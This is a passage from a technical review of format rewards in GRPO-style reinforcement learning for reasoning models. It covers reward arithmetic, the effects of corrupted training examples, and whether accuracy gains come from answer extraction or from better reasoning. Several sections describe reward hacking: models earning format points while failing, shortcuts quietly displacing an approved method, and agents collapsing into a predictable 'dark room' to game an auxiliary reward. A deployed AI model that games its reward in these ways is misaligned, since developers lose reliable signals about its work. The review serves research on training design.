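| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
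| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The figure for the starting model is the average of its four scores; the paper prints 56.7%, which does not match them.

Damaging the content of individual steps usually lowered scores by only a few points, even when it produced statements like "1+1=3", but disrupting the sequence of steps removed most or all of the benefit of training. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the overall logical structure of the examples and that local mistakes have little effect.

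The subtitle overstates this. When every digit was random, accuracy fell to 2.7%, far below that of the starting model, so content matters once the damage is severe enough. The solutions with wrong final answers were also genuine attempts by a capable model and probably contained much sound reasoning. Small differences in the table mean little because two of the benchmarks are short competitions. For example, removing 20% of the keywords appeared to hurt more than removing 50%.

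In this study, "structure" means that the steps follow from one another, which is different from having the right number of markers. Removing every "wait" and "but" lowered the score by 3.3 points, while shuffling the steps lowered it by 10.2 points even though every keyword remained. The models trained on shuffled steps wrote longer responses and used more reasoning keywords than the one trained on undamaged examples. More than 92% of their responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. They also referred to calculations and cases that they had never introduced.

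Another model learned from examples with 67% of the steps deleted. It used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the starting model's. It would still have earned a much higher reward for keywords or length. Li and colleagues point out that the shorter examples may explain part of the poor result. However, replacing steps with ones from other problems kept the examples close to their original length and did even more harm. Each replacement step came from a correct solution and made sense by itself, but was unrelated to the steps around it.

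The study therefore supports keeping steps in a coherent order in the examples a model imitates, but it did not test whether a reward can produce or preserve that order. Dong and Fan's tag comparison comes closer to measuring coherent order than a count does, because shuffling the steps would change its result. However, two steps with suitable labels can still contradict each other.

### Faulty examples before reinforcement learning

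Many developers fine-tune a model on worked examples before using reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much the quality of those examples still matters after reinforcement learning. They evaluated OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

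The example solutions were deliberately given six kinds of error, such as a miscalculation, a number with no source or a missing step. A program then carried the wrong number through the later steps, so a faulty solution remained internally consistent. The versions of the training data differed in where the error began, how many examples had one, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. There were 361 versions, including one without added errors.

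After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.61% with sound examples and averaged 13.80% when every example was faulty. After GRPO, the models reached about 60% at every level of damage. The worst version ended 1.83 percentage points below the model fine-tuned on sound examples. Accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards.

Misra and colleagues then reduced each example to a question about a sum, one line of reasoning inside think tags, and an answer. In the faulty version the sum was wrong, as in "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26." Fine-tuning on eight of these faulty examples, followed by GRPO, gave a score of 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for the full set of correct GSM8K solutions and 35.00% for GRPO with no examples. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model learns form from fine-tuning and learns how to reason during reinforcement learning.

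The gap between 35% and the other results suggests that some initial layout helps a small model a lot. The ranking among the layouts is less reliable. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, and there is no obvious reason why a model should learn more from wrong sums than from right ones, so chance may account for much of the difference.

"Form" also means something different here from "structure" in the study by Li and colleagues, because a one-line sum has no sequence of steps to keep in order. The eight examples showed the model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but the multi-step working that GSM8K requires had to come from what the model already knew and from reinforcement learning.

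## How a format reward changes the model during training

GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt, so the effect of a format reward depends on how many of them follow the template.

### Four groups of four

Suppose a model answers each problem four times, and a rollout earns one point for a correct answer and one for following the template. The table gives the advantages for four groups that might come up during training.

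| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One right and in the template, one wrong but in the template, two neither | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| All in the template, one right | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, one outside the template | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| All wrong, all in the template | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes all these advantages about 13% smaller but changes nothing else.

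The first group is typical of early training. Its second rollout has a wrong answer but a positive advantage, so the update makes the whole output more likely, including the faulty reasoning. With a reward for correctness alone, that rollout's advantage would have been −0.58. A smaller format weight reduces this side effect. If following the template earns 0.1 instead of 1, the advantages are 1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. The update then discourages the second rollout, though less strongly than the two that don't follow the template.

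In the second group, the advantages are exactly what correctness alone would give. To see why, let $a_i$ be rollout *i*'s score for correctness, $f_i$ its score for format, and $w$ the format weight, so that its total reward is $a_i + w f_i$. For any two rollouts in a group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$A_i - A_j = \frac{(a_i - a_j) + w\,(f_i - f_j)}{\sigma}$$

If both rollouts follow the template, $f_i - f_j$ is zero and only correctness can separate them. Another rollout in the group that breaks the template can change $\sigma$, which widens or narrows the gap between the two but cannot reverse their order. If the whole group follows the template, the format term drops out.

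The third group shows the reward's effect after the model has learned the layout. The one output that leaves the template gets an advantage of −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. With a format weight of $w$, the rewards are $w$, $w$, $w$ and 0 and their standard deviation is $0.433w$, so $w$ cancels in the advantage. SATQuest's weight of 0.05 would therefore have the same effect in this group as a weight of 1. A correct solution can also get −1.73 if all four answers are right and it alone lacks a closing tag.

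The model has nothing to learn from in the fourth group, and such groups are common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward only for correct answers, the share of groups with no differences in reward rose from about 40% to 69%. A format reward cannot create differences in a group where every rollout already follows the format.

Compliance may level off below 100%. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four rollouts per prompt describes a format reward that rose quickly and then stayed around 0.96. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The user's theory is that once all the outputs comply, the format reward has no further effect, but the KL penalty keeps pulling the model back towards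 its earlier behaviour until violations return. Nobody in the post tested this, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. If each output independently complies 96% of the time, all four comply for about 85% of prompts, and the format reward can affect training only on the remaining 15%.

### How a shortcut displaces an approved method

Imagine that a developer has approved a way of breaking problems into parts, and that the model gets the right answer 60% of the time when it follows it. The model also has a shortcut, such as writing a generic plan and then jumping to a familiar kind of answer, which is right 62% of the time. Both always fit the template. Their expected rewards are:

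- approved decomposition: 1 + 0.60 = 1.60
- shortcut: 1 + 0.62 = 1.62

The decomposition and the shortcut each receive one point from the format reward, so the 0.02 difference between them comes entirely from correctness. In any single group, the decomposition may score higher by chance. Over many thousands of groups, the shortcut scores higher more often, and the updates tend to make it more common. Format compliance stays at 100% throughout, so a developer who monitors only that figure would not notice the change.

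Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such a competition ends. In their simplified theory, the model first picks a reasoning pattern, and each pattern then leads to a right answer at a fixed rate. Training maximises the expected reward for correctness minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. At the optimum, the odds of using one pattern rather than another are

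$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{difference in success rate}}{\beta}\right)$$

They give 0.001 as a typical value of $\beta$. A difference of 0.02 then multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A model that initially used the approved decomposition 99% of the time would end up using the shortcut almost always. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the factor is 7.4, and the same model would use the shortcut about 7% of the time. A strong KL penalty can protect an approved method in a way that a format reward cannot, but it also limits other changes, including improvements.

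Training can take a long time to reach the optimum. Suppose the model also guesses on some problems and is usually wrong when it does. Its overall accuracy may then be below 60%, so the decomposition and the shortcut are both better than average and can both become more common as guessing declines. Chen and colleagues prove that if the best pattern is rare at first, it may take extremely long to overtake the second best. A short training run could therefore end with the decomposition still more common than the shortcut.

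Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. They first fine-tuned models to write think and answer tags, then trained them with PPO, an older method related to GRPO, on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the models used the most successful reasoning patterns more often, but a pattern's success rate sometimes hardly changed. Another language model sorted much of the reasoning into these patterns, so the categories are somewhat rough.

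Reinforcement learning does not always lead a model to adopt its most accurate style of solution. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several recognisable styles, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers only. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 28% of its solutions in the style of a dataset called TinyGSM and more than twice as many in the style of another, OpenMathInstruct1. Within one pass over the training problems, it had switched mostly to the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. They then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data. This second model began with a similar mix of styles, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate at the start, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy. In another experiment,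 a model that had also been trained on a third style kept writing some solutions in natural language when the KL penalty was ten times larger, with little loss of accuracy.

A strict format check could have distinguished these styles, since each dataset's solutions look different, but it could not distinguish two methods that fill the same think block with ordinary sentences.

### Bonuses, penalties and conditions

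Developers can combine the two scores in other ways. The table compares a bonus for following the template, a penalty for breaking it, a rule that the answer counts only if the template is intact, and a mixture of the last two.

| Output | Bonus | Penalty | Condition | Penalty and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, template intact | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, template broken | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
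| Wrong answer, template intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, template broken | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under GRPO, a format penalty has the same effect as a format bonus. Every figure in the penalty column is one less than the figure beside it in the bonus column. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this constant disappears and the two designs produce identical advantages in every group. Both designs also give the same reward to a right answer in a broken template as to a wrong answer in an intact one. Weighting correctness and format differently breaks that tie. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum of the two scores, which gives $1-\lambda$ for a right answer in the wrong format and $\lambda$ for a wrong answer in the right format. With the paper's $\lambda$ values of 0.2 and 0.4,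 the right answer earns more. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to use a search engine, a larger $\lambda$ made training converge faster, but too large a value led the model to overfit to the format.

**Making correct format a condition for credit** means that a wrong answer earns nothing for being well formatted. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which also concerns search agents, multiplies the answer score by a format score of 0 or 1. Applied to the first group of the earlier example, this rule lowers the second rollout's advantage from 0.30 to −0.58. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends combining the scores in this way after a model earned format points while failing the problems.

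The drawback is that when no rollout is right, all four score zero whether or not they follow the template, so a weak model gets no help in learning it. Several teams therefore also give some reward for format alone. For *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, an output that breaks the format scores 0 and is not graded, while one that follows it gets 0.1 and goes on to grading. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) similarly gives 0.1 for format and up to 0.9 for accuracy, and its format check also requires that the reasoning not be empty. If all four answers are wrong and only one breaks the format, the 0.1 difference is enough under the GRPO formula to give that one the full advantage of −1.73.

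The mixed design in the last column comes from *DeepResearcher* (2025), which deducts a point for a broken format and otherwise scores the output by how many words its answer shares with the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), on assigning billing codes to hospital stays, sets the penalty at 2 points. In both cases, an output that follows the template scores higher than one that doesn't, even if its answer is entirely wrong and the other's is correct.

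When answers earn partial credit, a format bonus can make a wrong answer score higher than a partly correct one. One of the rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives 0.1 for a valid format only if the answer shares no words with the correct one; otherwise the reward is the word-overlap score. If the correct answer is one word, a 40-word answer that contains it would score about 0.05, so the model would earn about twice as much by leaving that word out.

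A designer can also reverse the condition and reward an easy property only when the answer is right. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* with a reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens, which, like following a template, is easier than answering correctly. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Rewarding short responses only when they were correct kept the model from optimizing for length at the start of training and largely prevented an early drop in correctness. If format were rewarded this way, a right answer in a broken template would still earn the correctness reward.

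Each of these designs changes the penalty for a violation or which responses can earn credit for the layout. But they all use only the answer and the result of the format check, so none of them evaluates the content of the reasoning. When every response in the group follows the template, all four columns of the table also lead to the same advantages.

### Which reward the model learns first

Most developers expect a model to learn the format before it learns to answer accurately. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) gives format a weight of only 0.1 because it is easier to learn than accuracy. In *GHPO* (2025), two training methods reached nearly the maximum format reward early and stayed there, although one was much more accurate throughout. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the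 same early plateau.

In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) tracked how the length of the reasoning changes in this period. They trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on questions about images, such as how many blocks remain after someone removes a few. A rollout received 1 point for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags, plus a score for accuracy. When the models were trained without worked examples first, their reasoning initially became shorter. Around the time the format reward peaked, the reasoning began to lengthen again and accuracy started to rise quickly. The length eventually settled. Tan and colleagues call this **greedy reward stratification**. They infer that the model simplifies its output to learn the template, then improves on the harder accuracy reward once it has no more to gain from the format reward.

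This is plausible because the training compares rewards within a group of outputs. While some outputs break the template, a short block is probably an easy way to earn the format point. Once all the outputs follow the template, their rewards can differ only in accuracy. But the only evidence is timing, since the team did not run the same training without the format reward. The recovery in length also does not show that the recovered text helps the model answer correctly.

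They describe a second early effect, a sharp drop in test accuracy on the counting task that reversed within the first 100 steps. The model had been answering directly and now had to write its reasoning first. In one example from step 10, its reasoning led to a wrong answer on a question it had previously got right.

Tan and colleagues also tried a longer template, with extra tags for a summary and a caption describing the image. The longer template raised average accuracy on a task about how objects in a scene had moved, from 36.5% to 38.0% for the smaller model and from 60.3% to 62.3% for the larger one, across three test sets. (The paper gives the smaller model's starting average as 33.7%, which leaves out one of the test sets and makes the gain look bigger.) For models trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning, the extra tags lowered accuracy, from 67.6% to 64.0% and from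 66.0% to 65.5%. The researchers suggest that these models had already learned from the examples to describe the image, so the tags added little.

Models do not always learn the layout first. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had nearly stopped improving. The scale of the rewards may explain this order. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness could easily outweigh differences in layout. He and colleagues conclude more generally that small remaining fluctuations in a reward the model has already mastered can obscure the signal from one it is still learning. They propose giving more weight to whichever reward currently varies most relative to its average.

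### When every rollout fails

On hard tasks, every rollout in a group often fails, and the model then learns nothing from a reward based only on the outcome. This is a common reason for adding other rewards. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed rollouts that would all have scored 0 might instead score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the model can learn from the one that used its tools best.

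Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can go wrong. The main experiments use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. Wang also made it predict features of its next observation and rewarded increases in the accuracy of those predictions from one step to the next. Over a whole attempt, this extra reward could total at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

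In a group where every attempt fails, however, the 10 points play no part. Rollout *i*'s reward is

$$R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$$

where $C$ is the same for the whole group, $s_i$ is the prediction score, $\lambda$ is its weight and $p_i$ is a small penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction term accounts for nearly all the differences within the group, the advantage becomes

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

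with $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ the mean and standard deviation of the prediction scores. The weight cancels, just as the format weight did in the all-wrong group above. Making the extra reward smaller therefore does not make it safer, unless it becomes so small that something else dominates the differences.

Wang tested this with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at every weight, with no trend. They exceed 1.73 because the program compared up to 200 individual steps at once, not four whole attempts. The agents predicted their observations perfectly but ended up completing 1% of tasks or fewer. According to Wang, training favoured familiar, predictable situations, which led to fewer successes, more groups of failures and still more pressure to be predictable. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise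 does not just sit in a dark room.

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward.

Wang proved the result for prediction rewards and did not test a format reward. The cancellation depends only on the algebra, so it also applies to format rewards, but the collapse probably doesn't. Wang also proves that an extra reward loses its influence once it no longer varies within a group. A format reward usually stops varying quickly, because most models can learn to comply almost every time, whereas the prediction reward continued to vary until the agents had stopped succeeding. The ordinary GRPO runs also included the invalid-action penalty, the closest thing to a format reward in these experiments, and did not collapse.

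Removing the division can also stop a model from learning the template. Liu and colleagues tried this on the same tool-calling task as He and colleagues, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training with the division, 76% of outputs followed the required format. Without it, none did, although accuracy was nearly the same. On this task, the model seems to have needed the division to learn the format, probably because dividing enlarges small differences in layout when the rollouts in a group are about equally correct.

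## What format rewards do to accuracy

A model can learn a template with little change in accuracy, as in the tool-calling comparison by Liu and colleagues. Other experiments have found large gains and large losses. Some rewarded only format, while others added a format reward to an outcome reward.

### Rewarding format alone

A model rewarded only for format gets no information about whether its answers are right, but its accuracy can still rise a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on copies of a single problem. With an outcome reward, its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%.

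When the model received a point for any final answer that the grading program could extract, right or wrong, its MATH500 score still rose about 29 points to 65.4%, which was 7.4 points below the score with the outcome reward. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average was 17.6% before training, 29.2% with the format reward and 35.0% with the outcome reward. Training on 1,209 problems instead of one made almost no difference to the format-only result.

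The model may not have needed a reward to improve. When Wang and colleagues trained it using only a term that makes its choice of tokens more random, its MATH500 score rose to 63.4% within 20 steps, before further training reduced the outputs to noise. The researchers suspect this gain also came from better formatting, but they did not test that.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a format reward with a reward for correct answers on six models. The format reward gives a point if symbolic mathematics software can read the answer as a valid expression. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another school competition. The last column gives the gain from the format reward alone as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

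| Model | Before training | Format only | Correct answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

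On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two runs were nearly indistinguishable for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the improvement. The format-only run then levelled off and had barely improved further by step 100. This is expected with GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of rollouts and so provides little training signal once nearly every rollout complies with the format.

The shares in the table vary a lot between model families. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored almost nothing at first, so producing readable answers could account for most of its gain. Mathstral's score on MATH500 rose only from 51.4% to 52.0% with the format reward, but reached 61.8% when Xin and colleagues rewarded correct answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two in the averages mean little.

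Models that already follow instructions have less to gain. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a format-only reward as a control for their method, which rewards a model for being confident. They tested six instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. The format reward raised the score in all 30 cases, but half the gains were below 2.5 points. They trained and tested on the same problems for every benchmark except GSM8K, where the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

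The two largest gains were on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions with four options each. Five of the six models started below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the grading program was missing many of their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 22.5% to 34.0%. On harder mathematics, the confidence reward usually did better than the format reward. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% on AIME 2024 before training, 15.6% after format-only training and 27.0% after training with the confidence reward.

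Format-only training can also sharply reduce accuracy. In a small experiment on GSM8K, a reward for using answer tags raised the format compliance of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 43.8% to 100%, but its accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The accuracy measure took the last number in the output as the answer, with or without tags, so missing tags cannot explain the fall. Most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, by which time compliance had reached 96.8%.

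This was a single run with 100 training problems and 50 test problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss. A format-only reward does not discourage a model from abandoning its working if it can produce the tags more reliably without it. It is unclear why this model lost its accuracy when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained so much.

### Extraction gains and reasoning gains

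A benchmark score depends on whether the model reaches the right answer and whether the grading program finds it. Reported accuracy can therefore rise through an **extraction gain**, where the program finds more of the answers the model was already giving, or a **reasoning gain**, where the model solves more problems. An extraction gain requires no change in the reasoning.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated format compliance from accuracy by grading every output twice. The strict score counts a correct answer only if it is in the required tags or box, while the lenient score counts it anywhere in the output. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers in the required format, then tested it on MATH-500. The strict score rose by 13 points and the lenient score by 3. On GSM8K, the strict score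 rose by 23 points and the lenient score by 5.

In one GSM8K problem about DVDs, the original model got the right answer, 7, but failed under strict grading because it left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and put the 7 in tags.

Du and colleagues found that their scores roughly follow the formula

$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

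where the tag rate is the share of outputs with a valid tag or box around the answer. In their main run, lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.8% and the tag rate from 9.2% to 53.3%. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. If only the tag rate had changed, the formula would give a strict accuracy of 14.7%, whereas if only lenient accuracy had changed, it would give 2.8%. Nearly all of the strict gain was therefore an extraction gain.

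They could also produce most of this effect without training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to identify the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Many responded to paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs or the symbols around formulas. Adding these features to the original model's activity, at the right strength, raised its tag rate to 60.0% and its strict accuracy to 19.2%. The lenient score reached 33.3%, but the margins of error were so wide that it may not have changed.

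Longer training did improve the reasoning. In that evaluation, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% before any training to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps, when the tag rate was 98.3%. The strict score rose from 5.0% to the same 40.8%, a gain of about 36 points, while the model's ability to reach the right answer improved by about 11.

Extraction gains can also make training in mathematics appear to improve performance in other subjects. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu graded the same outputs with answer extractors from public code and with a new one that recognises a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box.

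For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the new one. Lyu calculates that 82% of the apparent gain was a change in format. Among out-of-domain outputs in which the new extractor found an answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. (These two percentages include some pairs beyond the four.) When language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, the share attributed to format was 77%.

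The choice of extractor can reverse the result. Four extractors graded the same Qwen2.5-7B outputs on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge. Training appeared to improve accuracy by 30.6 points under an extractor that accepts only boxed answers, by 9.8 under Lyu's extractor, and by 1.0 under one that also looks for letters in the surrounding text. Under the fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", accuracy appeared to fall by 1.8 points.

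Lyu's result does not apply to every model. For one 32-billion-parameter pair of base and trained models, the format share was only 2.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The base model already boxed nearly all its answers when the prompt asked it to. Box-only extractors also showed almost no extraction gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where base and trained models both boxed almost every answer that Lyu's extractor could find.

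### Learning to finish an answer

Some gains fit neither description. In the experiment with the sail problem, Wang and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each output contained the right answer, boxed or not. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 35.8% on MATH500 with this judge and 36.0% with the usual grading program, so there were hardly any correct but unboxed answers for a better extractor to find.

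As many as 40% of the outputs ended in repetition, which can keep a model from giving a final answer. Over 60 steps of training with the outcome reward, the share of outputs with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 97.4%, and the judge's score rose with it to 70.6%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to stop and give an answer. Ring-Zero's stricter format targeted a similar weakness by requiring a proper ending.

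A model can become more useful by finishing its answers without learning any new mathematics. Putting the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, with no training, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 59.0%. After step 60, however, the share of boxed answers stopped rising while the grading program's score rose slowly from 69.8% to 74.0%, so formatting is a less likely explanation for that later gain. Wang and colleagues used the judge only on the run with the outcome reward, so it is an inference that the format-only run improved for the same reason.

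### Adding a format reward to an outcome reward

Most developers who use a format reward also reward correct answers. The evidence is mixed on whether adding the format reward makes models more accurate than rewarding correct answers alone.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only, and all ten improved. They also tried a stricter reward on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which gave −1 to any output that broke the required format, for example by not boxing the answer. Llama's outputs quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

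One explanation is that a strict format rule restricts exploration, the variety of attempts from which reinforcement learning selects. Many base models cannot follow the format reliably at first, so the rule penalizes correct solutions along with wrong ones. This explanation fits Llama well but Qwen less well, since Qwen rarely broke the format at the start.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) also got better results without a format reward. They used PPO to train a search agent from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. After each search, the agent rewrites its notes in a tagged block, and the system deletes the older material. On tasks that combine two questions, the agent answered an average of 0.709 questions correctly after training on outcomes alone, but 0.466 when training included a format reward.

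*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate format reward. The prompt describes the think and answer tags, and the reward is 1 if the text in the answer tags matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The base models often followed the format even before this training, and compliance rose quickly once it began. Trained with PPO, the 32-billion-parameter version outscored a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base with the R1-Zero method, and it needed only a tenth as many training steps. Hu and colleagues conclude that complicated rewards are unnecessary and may invite reward hacking.

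Open-Reasoner-Zero's reward still enforces part of the format, because a correct answer outside the answer tags earns nothing. In the small GSM8K experiment, where Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct could earn the accuracy reward by stating the correct answer anywhere in its output, format compliance fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a template without a separate format bonus, but not that it would learn one with no incentive.

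In the same small experiment, a reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format raised format compliance from 39.0% to 83.8%. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%, close to the 33.5% reached with the accuracy reward alone. The format reward badly hurt this model's accuracy when used by itself, but adding it to the accuracy reward did little harm.

The strongest evidence for adding a format reward comes from search agents. Jin and colleagues compared training with and without one for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in base and instruction-tuned versions, using PPO and GRPO. The table shows how many points the format reward added to average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets.

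| Size | Base, PPO | Base, GRPO | Instruct, PPO | Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | +8.6 | +7.0 | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| 7 billion | +0.3 | +7.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 14 billion | −2.0 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +2.5 |

With the format reward, accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues write that the reward consistently improves performance. On average, accuracy rose by 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 points for instruction-tuned ones. Jin and colleagues attribute the larger gains to base models' difficulty in following the instructions for calling the search engine.

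### Why the results differ

The harshness of the penalty probably explains some of the disagreement. Suppose that early in training a model produces two right answers outside the template, one wrong answer inside it and one wrong answer outside it. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three rewards: correctness alone, the weighted sum from Jin and colleagues with a format weight of 0.2, and the penalty from Zeng and colleagues.

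| Output | Correctness only | Weighted sum | Penalty of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, template broken (two outputs) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, template intact | −1.00 | −0.70 | 1.73 |
| Wrong answer, template broken | −1.00 | −1.26 | −0.58 |

Under the weighted sum, the two correct solutions still get the highest advantages. Under the penalty, the update reinforces only the wrong answer in the right template, and it discourages the correct solutions as much as the output that is wrong and also misses the template. The weighted sum can therefore teach the template while preserving most of the signal about correctness.

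How often the model follows the template at the start of training determines how often such groups occur. If nearly every output already follows it, the model has little to learn from a format reward. This may be why instruction-tuned models gained so little on average in the search experiments. A model that rarely complies can gain a lot from a mild bonus, but it can collapse under a harsh penalty, which discourages more of its correct work.

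The effect on accuracy also depends on **whether a program has to read the intermediate output**. On a mathematics problem, a program has to read only the final answer. A search agent must write each query in the right tags, or the search doesn't run and the agent has to answer without the results.

The scores on individual datasets for the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO support this explanation. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-step factual questions, the format reward raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.8%. On Bamboogle, where the agent must combine several facts, it raised accuracy from 8.8% to 32.3%. If the reward had only made final answers easier to extract, the scores would probably have risen by more similar proportions. The agent more likely became better at searching, although a count of successful searches would be more direct evidence.

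MEM1 does not fully fit this account. Its agent also had to write readable queries, yet it did much worse with a format reward. The outcome reward already encouraged the correct query format, since an unreadable query returns nothing useful. Jin and colleagues, who used the same base model and also trained with PPO, found that adding a format reward gained only 0.3 points, so it may have had little left to improve. That would explain why the format reward didn't help in MEM1, but not why it hurt so much.

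These three factors could plausibly explain why the results disagree, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, prompts and training settings. A proper test would vary the penalty and the starting compliance separately, using one model and one task.

### Accuracy and reasoning structure

A change in accuracy does not show whether a model kept its reasoning structure. An extraction gain is the clearest example, because putting the same answer in a box can raise the score without changing the steps before it. A model can also get better at solving problems by changing its method, for example by replacing an approved decomposition with a slightly more accurate shortcut.

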